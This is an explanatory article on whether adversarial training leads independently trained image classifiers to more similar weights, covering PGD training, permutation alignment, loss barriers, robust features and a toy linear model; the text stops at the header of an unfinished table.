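# Do adversarially trained networks reach more similar weights than standard networks of equal accuracy?

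## Adversarial training and the question of similar solutions

Adversarial training trains a neural network on inputs that an algorithm has altered, within a set limit, to make the network's error as large as possible. Researchers use it mostly to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images that the classifier gets wrong after changes so slight that a person may not notice them. Standard training minimises error on the unmodified examples. Two networks that begin standard training from different random values usually finish about equally accurate but with very different weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Adversarial training sets a stricter requirement, so one might expect fewer sets of weights to meet it and independent runs to finish with more similar weights.

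There is little evidence on whether adversarially trained networks reach more similar weights, and it is mixed. In several settings their internal representations, the patterns of activity that images produce inside the network, are more similar, but this depends on the dataset and on how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared standard networks with robust ones, which keep much of their accuracy under adversarial changes to images. On ImageNet1k, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, representations grew more alike as robustness rose, but the networks agreed less often on what the photographs showed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and one other dataset, the representations of ordinary images did not consistently converge. *Measuring Representational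 Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports a narrower similarity on CIFAR-10, where adversarially trained networks of different designs tend to ignore the same changes to an image.

### How training arrives at different weights

An image classifier passes pixel values through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces a score for each class. ResNet-50, a common design, has 25.6 million adjustable numbers, and VGG-16 has 138.4 million. A network's adjustable numbers, listed in a fixed order, form a vector usually called θ, so a trained network is a point in a space of many millions of dimensions.

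Training starts from random weights. The algorithm takes a small batch of images and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's scores are from the correct labels. It then finds the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the other way. The order of the data determines which images are used at each step. Each gradient also depends on the current weights, so an early difference between two runs can grow.

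Two training runs can diverge from an almost identical start. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, then repeated the run with every random choice held fixed and one weight in the first layer changed by the smallest amount the computer could store. The two networks differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data and by 10.42 after three. By the end of training their accuracies were 90.0% and 90.12%, but the networks were still different. Across many such runs, the one-bit change produced roughly as much variation in performance as a new random start. Changing only the random start, or only the order of the data, gave pairs of networks that disagreed on about 10.7% of test images, slightly more than the roughly 10% that each network got wrong.

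The weights differ too. A usual way to compare two weight vectors is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\frac{\theta_1^\top\theta_2}{\lVert\theta_1\rVert\,\lVert\theta_2\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that standard networks from different random starts had weight vectors "essentially orthogonal" to one another, although the networks reached similar accuracy. This held for a small network with 64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and for a larger one with 90%. More recently, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports the same pattern for small networks that classify handwritten digits: low cosine similarity between independently trained networks, and substantial disagreement in their predictions.

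Equal accuracy does not guarantee similar weights, because accuracy is a single number and θ contains millions. Different weights can compute exactly the same function, for instance when two networks have the same hidden units in a different order. They can also compute different functions that make the same number of mistakes but on different images.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured how often networks make different mistakes by training one on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with only the random seed changed. Accuracy was nearly the same in every run, averaging 94.42% with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, but results on individual images varied much more. The network classified one test image correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. For the first image, there is about a 46% chance that exactly one of two randomly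 chosen runs classifies it correctly. Jordan also found that errors on different images were close to independent across runs. For these two images, 21.83% of the networks classified both correctly, compared with the 21.97% that independence predicts. Networks trained to a given accuracy therefore make roughly the same number of errors, but the images they get wrong vary much more.

### The adversarial objective

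Standard training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over examples, where an example is an image x with its correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a second optimisation inside that average:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

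L is the loss, δ is a change to the image, and the perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ. For each example, the inner part finds the change within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer part then picks weights that minimize the average of these worst-case losses. Setting ε to zero gives standard training, so one can vary robustness by changing ε and compare the resulting networks.

Standard training requires a network to classify each training image correctly, while the adversarial formula requires it to do so for every point within ε of the image as well. If the worst-case loss at an image is low enough, no permitted change to that image can make the network misclassify it.

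Adversarial training uses a single classifier, and the "adversary" is a search procedure that changes the classifier's inputs. The method has little in common with generative adversarial networks besides the name. Those consist of two networks trained against each other to generate convincing images. One produces synthetic images, and the other tries to tell them from real ones.

### One training step with projected gradient descent

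No practical method finds the exact inner maximum for a large network. The usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), which performs gradient ascent on the loss when used as an attack, despite its name. One training step on a batch of images goes as follows.

1. Add a small random change, within the budget, to each image.
2. Hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
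3. If the total change now exceeds the budget, project it back, which means replacing the altered image with the nearest one the budget allows.
4. Repeat the climb and the projection a set number of times.
5. Hold the altered images fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

For a budget that limits the change to each pixel separately, steps 2 and 3 come to

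$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big),$$

where α is the step size, sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, S is the set of permitted changes and Π is the projection. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. Take a pixel whose original value is 100. It may end anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 103 and the loss keeps rising with brightness: it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. The same happens to every pixel in the image at once. With seven such steps before each weight update, the computer works out about eight gradients where standard training needs one.

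This procedure is less secure than the formula suggests in two ways. First, PGD might stop at a poor local maximum and miss a much worse change elsewhere in the budget. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images. They found many separate maxima with very similar loss values, so gradient methods are unlikely to find a far worse one, though it could still exist. Second, the weight update in step 5 needs a justification, because the worst-case image changes when the weights do. Danskin's theorem justifies the update for smooth functions and exact maxima, but neither condition holds for real networks. The case for the update therefore rests on the experiments by Mądry and colleagues, in which the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

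PGD also uses the network's current weights to generate its altered images. Two runs that start from different weights therefore train on somewhat different inputs, even when they use the same original images in the same order. Any tendency of adversarial training to lead networks to a common solution has to outweigh this extra variation.

### Budgets, and two kinds of accuracy

A budget must specify how to measure the size of a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L-infinity budget lets the adversary change every value in the image by up to ε. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an L2 budget limits the overall size of the change and lets the adversary choose how to distribute it across the image.

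A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, each scaled here to run from 0 to 1. Under an L2 budget of 1, the adversary can change one value from 0 to 1 or shift all 3,072 by about 0.018 each. Under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, about 0.031, the adversary cannot make the single large change but can shift every value by 0.031, which has an L2 length of about 1.7 and so exceeds the L2 budget. Values of ε from L2 and L-infinity studies are therefore not directly comparable. Klabunde and colleagues used L2 budgets, from 0.25 up to 3 on ImageNet1k and up to 1 on CIFAR-10.

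Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy. With the same budget throughout, its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. These figures are historical, but stronger attacks generally find failures that weaker ones miss, so measured robust accuracy can overstate worst-case accuracy but not understate it.

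Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, by an amount that depends on the perturbation budget. In the ImageNet1k networks that Klabunde and colleagues compared, a standard ResNet-50 had 75.80% clean accuracy and 25.97% accuracy under an L2 attack of size 0.25. The same design trained against that budget had 74.13% clean accuracy and 67.42% accuracy under the attack. With a training budget of 3, clean accuracy fell to 62.83%. "Equal accuracy" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies clean or adversarial accuracy, and the most robust networks are the hardest to match with standard ones on clean images.

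### Same weights, same representations, same predictions

We can check whether two networks that sort photographs have the same weights by lining up and comparing the numbers inside them, without giving either network a photograph.

To compare representations, researchers choose a layer, often the one just before the final scores, and record its activations on many photographs. Two networks have similar representations if they arrange the photographs in much the same way, for example if both place a spaniel close to other dogs and far from cats and birthday cakes. To compare predictions, researchers look only at the final labels. Agreement is the share of photographs to which both networks give the same label, right or wrong.

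Two networks of the same design with identical weights must have identical representations and predictions. But matching predictions don't imply matching representations or weights, since both networks might answer "dog" when one responds mainly to the ears and the other to the fur. Two networks might also represent photographs almost identically and still disagree about some of them, because a spaniel near the final layer's boundary between two classes can fall on either side.

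Comparing weights number by number requires two networks with the same architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections. Klabunde and colleagues compared networks of different architectures, so their results can show that robust networks represent images alike, but not that adversarial training leads two networks of the same architecture to similar weights.

### The universality hypothesis

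Interest in this question comes largely from interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed three speculative claims for the field. The first is that networks consist of features, such as a unit that responds to curves at a certain angle. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, small subnetworks that carry out a recognisable computation. The third, the universality hypothesis, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

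Working out what a single feature does can take days of inspection. If the same features recur across networks, that work carries over, and Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers could fill in over time. If they do not recur, researchers would have to concentrate on a few networks of particular importance to society and hope that these do not change every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and others have to be learned again.

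They called their own evidence anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and units that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in several architectures and in networks trained on different collections of photographs. But these are simple features from early layers, and they warned that correlation alone proves little, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies will often respond to the same pictures. Earlier, in *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) had trained four copies of one network from different random starts, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. Many units had a near-perfect counterpart in another copy, while others had no close match.

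Strict universality therefore looks doubtful for standard networks. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) introduced adversarial training as a possible way to achieve it, proposing in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations whatever their architecture. If they are right, a researcher who studies the internals of one robust network also learns something about how the others represent images.

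## When two sets of weights count as similar

A weight vector lists a network's hidden units in an arbitrary order. Two vectors can therefore be far apart and still describe the same network, so a claim that adversarial training makes weights more similar needs to state how it measures similarity. Researchers use four main measures. From the strictest to the most lenient, they are:

- the raw distance, or the cosine similarity, between the two weight vectors;
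- the same quantity after permutation alignment, which reorders one network's hidden units to match the other's;
- the loss barrier on the straight line between the aligned networks, which is how much worse the networks on that line perform than the two at its ends;
- the existence of any low-loss path between the two networks, even a curved one.

Networks with identical weight vectors pass all four tests. Networks that pass a lenient test can fail all the stricter ones.

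### Two networks that compute the same function

Take two tiny networks that receive one number, x, and pass it through two hidden units to a single output. Each unit is a ReLU, which multiplies x by an input weight and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 if it is not. Network A has input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1). Its first unit responds to positive numbers and its second to negative ones:

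$$A(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x.$$

For x = 3, the units output 3 and 0, and the network outputs 3. For x = −3, the units output 0 and 3, and the network outputs −3. Network B has input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 1), so it also computes x, but with the two units in the opposite order.

Written as vectors, A is (1, −1, 1, −1) and B is (−1, 1, −1, 1). They differ by 2 in each of four entries, so the distance between them is √16 = 4, the largest possible distance between two vectors of length 2. Their cosine similarity is −1. Their average is four zeros, a network that outputs 0 for every input. Swapping B's two units, along with their input and output weights, turns B into (1, −1, 1, −1) and reduces the distance to 0 without changing what B computes.

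Real networks have far more equivalent versions. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) put the number of reorderings at about 10^3498 for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, and at about 10^55109 for ResNet-50. Randomly shuffling the units of a large network would usually produce a weight vector nearly orthogonal to the original. The nearly orthogonal weights that Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan found in independently trained networks are therefore weak evidence that those networks differ in more than the order of their units.

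### Rescaling

Rescaling a unit's weights, like reordering units, can leave the function unchanged. A ReLU unit's output doubles when its input doubles, so an input weight of 2 with an output weight of 0.5 has the same effect as two weights of 1: 0.5 × ReLU(2x) = ReLU(x). Making this change to network A's first unit gives the weights (2, −1, 0.5, −1), about 1.12 from the originals. With a factor of 100 instead of 2, the distance is about 99. No reordering removes the difference, even though the function is the same.

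One remedy is to scale every unit's incoming weights to a fixed length before the comparison and adjust its outgoing weights to compensate. Training may already do part of this through weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights. The penalty is 4.25 for the pair (2, 0.5) but only 2 for the equivalent pair (1, 1), so it favours the balanced pair. Ainsworth and colleagues trained their convolutional networks with weight decay and did not correct for rescaling separately. They also mention that features can move from one layer to another, and say it is unclear how much all these other symmetries matter.

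### Similar statistics are weaker evidence

A much weaker notion of similarity compares only summary statistics, such as the mean, spread or total length of each layer's weights. These statistics are convenient because they don't change when units are reordered, but they don't record which weight connects which units. For example, if network A keeps its input weights and its output weights change from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), each layer's mean, spread and length stay the same, but the network computes −x instead of x.

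Li and colleagues found something comparable in the activations of their four ImageNet networks. Average activation varied a lot between units within a network, but the distribution of these averages was almost identical across networks, even though many individual units had no counterpart. Networks trained with the same method could share such statistics without having learned the same weights.

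### How permutation alignment works

Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, align networks with a procedure based on the unit matching of Li and colleagues. To align network B to network A:

1. Pass the same images through both networks and record the activations of every unit in the first hidden layer.
2. Compute the correlation between each unit of A and each unit of B. Correlation ignores the scale of the activations, so a rescaled unit can still match.
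3. Pair the units one to one so that the total correlation is as high as possible.
4. Reorder the rows of B's weight matrix for this layer, since each row holds one unit's incoming weights. Then reorder the columns of the next layer's matrix in the same way, so that each outgoing weight stays with its unit.
5. Repeat for every hidden layer. The inputs and the output classes keep their order.

Step 3 is known as the assignment problem. Suppose A's first unit has correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with B's first and second units, and A's second unit has correlations of 0.8 and 0.1 with them. Matching the most correlated pair first gives a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, while the other pairing gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The Hungarian algorithm finds the highest total without trying every pairing, in time that grows with the cube of the number of units. In the earlier two-unit example, A's first unit and B's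 second have identical activations, so the algorithm pairs them and step 4 performs the swap.

If P is the matrix that reorders the units of layer ℓ, W the weights and b the biases (constants that each unit adds to its input), the whole operation on B is

$$W'_\ell=P_\ell W_\ell P_{\ell-1}^\top,\qquad b'_\ell=P_\ell b_\ell.$$

Alignment doesn't need many images. Tatro and colleagues got the same alignment for networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, whether they used 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 images.

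Ainsworth and colleagues also proposed weight matching, which needs no images. It looks for the reordering of B that brings its weight vector as close as possible to A's. Here the layers depend on one another, because reordering one layer changes the columns of the next. The problem is NP-hard for networks with more than one hidden layer, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The method therefore improves one layer at a time, with the others fixed, until nothing changes. This took 3 seconds for a network with three hidden layers and 33 seconds for ResNet-50.

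The method was checked by shuffling a network's units and trying to undo the shuffle. In a handful of tests, three or four passes over the layers recovered the exact order. That is reassuring, but a perfect match existed in those tests. For two independently trained networks, nobody knows the best possible match, so the distance measured after alignment is an upper limit on the smallest possible distance. If an alignment method works better on robust networks than on standard ones, the comparison will exaggerate how similar robust networks are relative to standard ones.

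### Loss barriers and curved paths

Each point on the straight line between two weight vectors is itself a network, whose weights are a mixture of the two. The loss barrier is the highest loss L on that line minus the average loss of the two ends:

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1} L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big).$$

In the two-unit example, suppose the task is to output x, the test inputs are 1 and −1, and the loss is the squared error. Both networks have a loss of 0. Their midpoint outputs 0 and has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1. After the swap, the barrier is 0. Two networks with a barrier close to zero are called linearly mode connected.

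Mode connectivity in general allows the path to bend. Tatro and colleagues looked for a curve r(t) that starts at one network, ends at the other and has the lowest average loss along its length:

$$\min_r\ \frac{\int_0^1 L(r(t))\,\lVert r'(t)\rVert\,dt}{\int_0^1\lVert r'(t)\rVert\,dt},\qquad r(0)=\theta_1,\quad r(1)=\theta_2.$$

Such a path can connect networks with very different weights. Suppose A and B (before the swap) each have a third unit whose weights are both 0. Starting from A, the third unit's input weight can rise to 1 without effect, because its output weight is 0. The output weight of 1 can then shift gradually from the first unit to the third without changing the network's output, because the two units now respond to x identically. The first unit's output weight is now 0, so its input weight can move to −1, which lets the unit take over from the second. A few more steps of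 this kind lead to B. The loss stays at 0 throughout, even though A and B are 4 apart. With only two units there is no such path, because some unit's input weight would have to pass through 0, and there the network could respond to positive numbers or to negative ones but not to both.

According to Ainsworth and colleagues, two groups showed in 2018 that simple curves without a barrier can connect trained networks, even without aligning their units first. If pairs of standard networks already pass this test, adversarially trained pairs have little room to do better. However, Tatro and colleagues found that curves between robust networks can have a barrier in robust loss, so for these networks it matters whether one measures the loss on clean or adversarial images.

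### Standard networks after alignment

Li and colleagues' results suggest that the order of units accounts for only part of the difference between standard networks. In the first layer, 17% of one network's units had no counterpart in another network that correlated with them above 0.5. The share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

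Some units may go unmatched because the two networks divide the same information among their units differently. One network might use six units to represent faces where another uses five, so a one-to-one pairing leaves one unit without a partner. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting each unit's activations from a weighted sum of the other network's units. An average of 4.7 units gave a reasonable prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. Predictions were poor in the three deeper layers, even with no limit on the number of units. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had learned different things there or the fitting procedure had failed.

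Ainsworth and colleagues found much closer agreement when they measured loss barriers. They trained pairs of networks from different random starts and with different data orders, aligned them, and measured the loss along the line between them. The barrier disappeared for simple networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It also disappeared for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, but only when the network was many times wider than usual, with more units in each layer. For two ResNet-50 networks of standard width on ImageNet, alignment reduced the barrier by 67%, and the network halfway between them classified 51.01% of images correctly. An earlier alignment method gave 1.38%, only slightly better than no alignment.

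Ainsworth and colleagues list several cases where the method fails besides narrow networks: networks early in training, VGG networks on MNIST, some simple networks trained with an unsuitable learning rate, and ConvNeXt, an architecture with unusually few permissible reorderings. They also built two small networks by hand that classify points in a square by checking whether the first coordinate is negative and whether the second is positive. One network checks the second coordinate in its first hidden layer and the first coordinate in its second hidden layer, and the other does the reverse. Both are perfectly accurate, but every reordering leaves a barrier between them. They conclude that low barriers come from the way standard training selects solutions and do not follow from the architecture. Adversarial training might select solutions differently, so its effect on barriers needs its own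 experiments.

Franke, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat part of this work in *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin*. They trained 1,600 simple networks on CIFAR-10, following the original design, and aligned and averaged them in pairs. They could not reproduce the zero barrier, and accuracy fell by much more than Ainsworth and colleagues had reported. The discrepancy might come from their independent reimplementation of the alignment code, but the result is still a reason not to assume that zero barriers are routine at ordinary widths.

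Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, measured barriers in classification error for VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10. Error on the line between two trained networks rose by about 70 percentage points before alignment, and by 3 to 8 points after one network's neurons were reordered to match the other's. The reordering computed at the end of training also worked on the same two networks at every earlier stage, so the match is unlikely to be an accident of the final weights.

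*Weak* linear connectivity means that each pair of networks has a reordering that removes the barrier between them, though a network may need a different reordering for each pair. *Strong* linear connectivity means that each network has a single reordering that works with all the others. To test for the strong version, Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, A, B and C, aligned A to C and B to C, and measured the barrier between A and B. If all three had the same weights in a different order, this would align A with B perfectly. The barrier stayed much higher than when they aligned A and B directly, although it shrank as the networks got wider. The alignment algorithms might partly explain this, but the simpler explanation is that A and B each resemble C in somewhat different ways.

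Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) report in *BUMP* that large loss barriers remain even after alignment at one and two times the standard network width. They trained 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of 4, 8 and 16 times the standard width, and aligned them in 50 pairs per width. They also credit Theus and colleagues (2025) with the first linear connections between transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Those connections required a broader class of symmetries than reordering. A remaining barrier may therefore mean that the networks differ, that the search missed the best reordering, or that some other symmetry separates them.

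### Why a low barrier does not show equal weights

A barrier measures the loss of the networks between two endpoints. It can be low because the endpoints are close together or because the loss hardly changes over a long distance. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) illustrates the second case with two 3 × 3 weight matrices. The first row is (−0.398, −0.003, 0.210) in one matrix and (−0.255, −0.319, −0.559) in the other. The distance between the matrices is about 1.24, three-quarters of the norm of the first. But multiplying either matrix by the input (0.974, −0.077, 0.213) gives about (−0.343, 1.119, 0.603). If all the inputs to a layer lie near this direction, the two matrices and every weighted average of them produce nearly the same outputs. The barrier would then be close to zero even though most of the weights differ.

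Kiss and colleagues observed something similar in full-size networks. When they moved a trained network's weights in a random direction, as far as the distance to its aligned partner, accuracy changed only slightly along the way. A change of that size is often harmless in these very wide networks, so steady accuracy along the line between two networks is weak evidence that their weights are close.

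Their main finding is also hard to reconcile with equal weights. If the aligned weights were equal, moving one network towards the other would change nothing. But when they moved a network of 16 times the standard width one-tenth of the way towards its aligned partner, its accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average, and its prediction changed on about 120 of 10,000 test images.

The networks that Franke and colleagues averaged must also have differed after alignment, because the total length of the weights fell almost linearly with each round of aligning and averaging. The average of two vectors of equal length is as long as the originals only if both point in the same direction. At a cosine similarity of 0.5, for example, the average is 13% shorter.

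### What a fair test would measure

The best way to compare adversarial with standard training is to correct for reordering and rescaling of the units, then measure the cosine similarity of the weights in each layer. Without the correction for reordering, two networks that differ only in the arbitrary order of their units would count as different. Cosine similarity is better than plain distance here because adversarial training might change the overall size of the weights, which would also affect plain distance.

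All the networks should have the same width, and the same method should align every pair. The test also needs a baseline, because alignment raises the similarity of any two networks, even unrelated ones. For example, if two layers each have 500 units with a single random incoming weight per unit, sorting the units by weight makes the layers look almost identical, although neither has learned anything. The effect is weaker when units have many incoming weights, but it does not vanish. Aligning pairs of untrained networks in the same way would show how much similarity alignment alone creates.

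Loss barriers on clean and adversarial images are also worth reporting because they indicate whether the remaining differences in weights affect performance. But if adversarially trained pairs had lower barriers than standard pairs, their weights could be closer or their loss could be flatter, and one would need the aligned similarities to tell which.

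## Why adversarial training might leave fewer solutions

The case for expecting adversarially trained networks to have similar weights has four premises:

1. Many different features of an image are enough for accurate classification, so standard training leaves a network a wide choice.
2. A perturbation budget rules out the fragile features.
3. The functions that remain are more alike.
4. Networks that compute similar functions have similar weights.

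Experiments on image classifiers largely support the first two, although standard networks may already share many of the features that a budget removes. The third is true of only some simple models. The fourth is false in general, so we could infer little about weights even from a strong result about functions.

### Many features can support accurate classification

The usual definitions come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the data. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst permitted change to every image:

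$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma\ >\ 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

Suppose a faint texture adds 0.01 to certain pixels in every image of one class and subtracts 0.01 in every image of the other. Scaled to ±1, this feature always matches the label, so its correlation with the label is 1. An adversary who can change each pixel by up to 0.02 can shift the scaled feature by 2, which turns the correlation into −1. Suppose also that a large shape adds or subtracts 0.5 and matches the label in 90% of images. Its correlation is only 0.8, but the same adversary can lower it by only 0.04. Standard training favours the texture, while adversarial training favours the shape and loses some clean accuracy. If the adversary could change each pixel by only 0.005, the texture would keep a correlation of 0.5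 and count as robust, so which features are fragile depends on the size of the allowed change.

To find out whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only such features matched the labels:

1. Take an image, for example of a dog, and choose another class, for example cat.
2. Change the image slightly until a standard network classifies it as a cat. To a person it still looks like a dog.
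3. Label the altered image "cat" and add it to the new training set.
4. Train a new network on this set in the standard way and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

When they chose the new class at random, the network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original images and 10% for guessing. In a second version, they gave every class a fixed replacement, such as cat for dog. Robust features then indicated the wrong class, but accuracy was still 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with fixed replacements, compared with 96.6% for normal training. Some of the accuracy with random classes may come from faint traces of robust features, but in the second version such traces could only lower accuracy.

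A network can therefore classify images far better than chance using only fragile features. But the premise requires equal accuracy, and a network restricted to these features did much worse on CIFAR-10 than one that could use everything. Comparisons of training algorithms provide other evidence for a wide choice of solutions. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that, on problems where the loss has many global minima, stochastic gradient descent tends to learn simpler features, while Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight, tends to learn a richer set.

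But independent runs might learn the same features even when many are available. Adversarial examples made for one standard network often fool others, and Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to non-robust features that the networks share. They used a ResNet-50 to make the mislabelled images with fixed replacement classes, then trained five architectures on them. The better an architecture did on ordinary test photographs after this training, the more often adversarial examples for the ResNet-50 fooled a standard network of that architecture. Standard networks thus seem to learn many of the same non-robust features.

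### What a budget removes

Adversarial training penalises a network for relying on features that the adversary can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether removing such features from the data is enough to produce robustness. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until it produced the same activations just before the final scores of an adversarially trained network. They gave the altered image the training image's label. It therefore contained the features that the robust network used, and anything left over from the unrelated image had no connection with the label. Standard training on these images gave good accuracy on both clean and adversarial test images. When they used a standard network to make the images instead, training on them gave good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

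Adversarial training also affects how a network responds to changes well beyond the training budget. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, took pairs of unrelated photographs and altered the first until a ResNet-50 represented it almost exactly like the second. With a standard network, a small change was enough, and the altered photograph still looked like the original. With a robust network, a close match required a change much larger than the training budget, and the result looked like the second photograph. So a robust network has much less freedom to represent very different photographs alike. However, the experiment examined one network at a time, and two networks could each have this property while using different features.

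Removing a feature makes networks more alike only if some of them used it and others did not. If they all used it, adversarial training removes something they had in common. The effect on similarity therefore depends on which features training removes at a given perturbation budget, and researchers disagree about this.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. Bugs vary from network to network, so training them away should make networks more similar, but removing non-robust features that most standard networks share should not. The overall effect would depend on the proportion of each kind, which may differ between datasets.

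The boundary between robust and non-robust features may also be blurred. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of robust ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A perturbation budget would then weaken parts of a feature rather than remove a separate set of features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as ordinary ones. A network should be able to learn good representations from non-robust features alone if they are equally useful. If they are less useful, standard training has fewer real alternatives than the experiments with mislabelled images suggest.

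Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, instead attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once. But an adversary can activate many features slightly, and their small overlaps with a target feature add up. In toy networks with 20 hidden units for 100 features, adversarially trained networks represented fewer features per unit than standard networks, and the average overlap between features was about half as large.

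They also tested ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Superposition can't be measured directly in these networks, so they trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks, as expected if their features overlap less. Less overlap could make robust networks more similar to each other, because there are fewer ways to arrange the overlapping features. But the experiments compare robust networks with standard ones, so they don't show whether two robust networks would reach the same arrangement.

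### A linear model with two copies of one input

A small example shows how a budget can reduce many solutions to one. The model receives two inputs that are always identical copies of a number x, which is either 1 or −1, and its task is to output x. With weights w₁ and w₂, it computes

$$w_1x+w_2x=(w_1+w_2)\,x,$$

so any two weights that sum to 1 give zero error.

Standard gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, because their inputs are identical. If a run starts from (0.9, 0), the weights must increase by 0.1 in total, so each gains 0.05 and the run ends at (0.95, 0.05). A run from (0, 0.9) ends at (0.05, 0.95). Both have zero training error, but the cosine similarity of their weights is only 0.10. Their outputs also differ when the two inputs are unequal. For (1, 0), the first model outputs 0.95 and the second 0.05. The training data never contain such inputs,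 so standard training does not correct the difference.

An adversary can create them. If it lowers only the first input by 0.5, the first model's output falls by 0.475 and the second model's by 0.025. For an L2 budget, the worst attack changes the inputs in the direction of the weight vector and adds ε‖w‖₂ to the error. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove the general formula. Here the worst-case loss per example is

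$$\big(|y-w^\top x|+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2\big)^2.$$

For a given sum s, the weights have the smallest L2 length when they are equal. When both are s/2, the expression inside the square is |1 − s| + ε|s|/√2. If ε is below √2, this falls as s rises from 0 to 1 and rises after that, so the only minimum is (0.5, 0.5), which also has zero clean error. Any method that finds this minimum reaches the same weights from either starting point, so the cosine similarity rises from 0.10 to 1 with no loss of clean accuracy.

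The result changes with an L-infinity budget. The adversary can now change both inputs by ε at once, so it adds ε(|w₁| + |w₂|) to the error. This is the L1 norm of the weights, and it equals 1 for (0.95, 0.05), for (0.5, 0.5) and for every other pair of non-negative weights that sum to 1. For a budget below 1, all these pairs tie for the lowest loss. With budgets of 0.5, the losses are:

| Weights | Clean loss | Worst-case loss, L2 | Worst-case loss, L-infinity |
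|---|---:|---:|---:|
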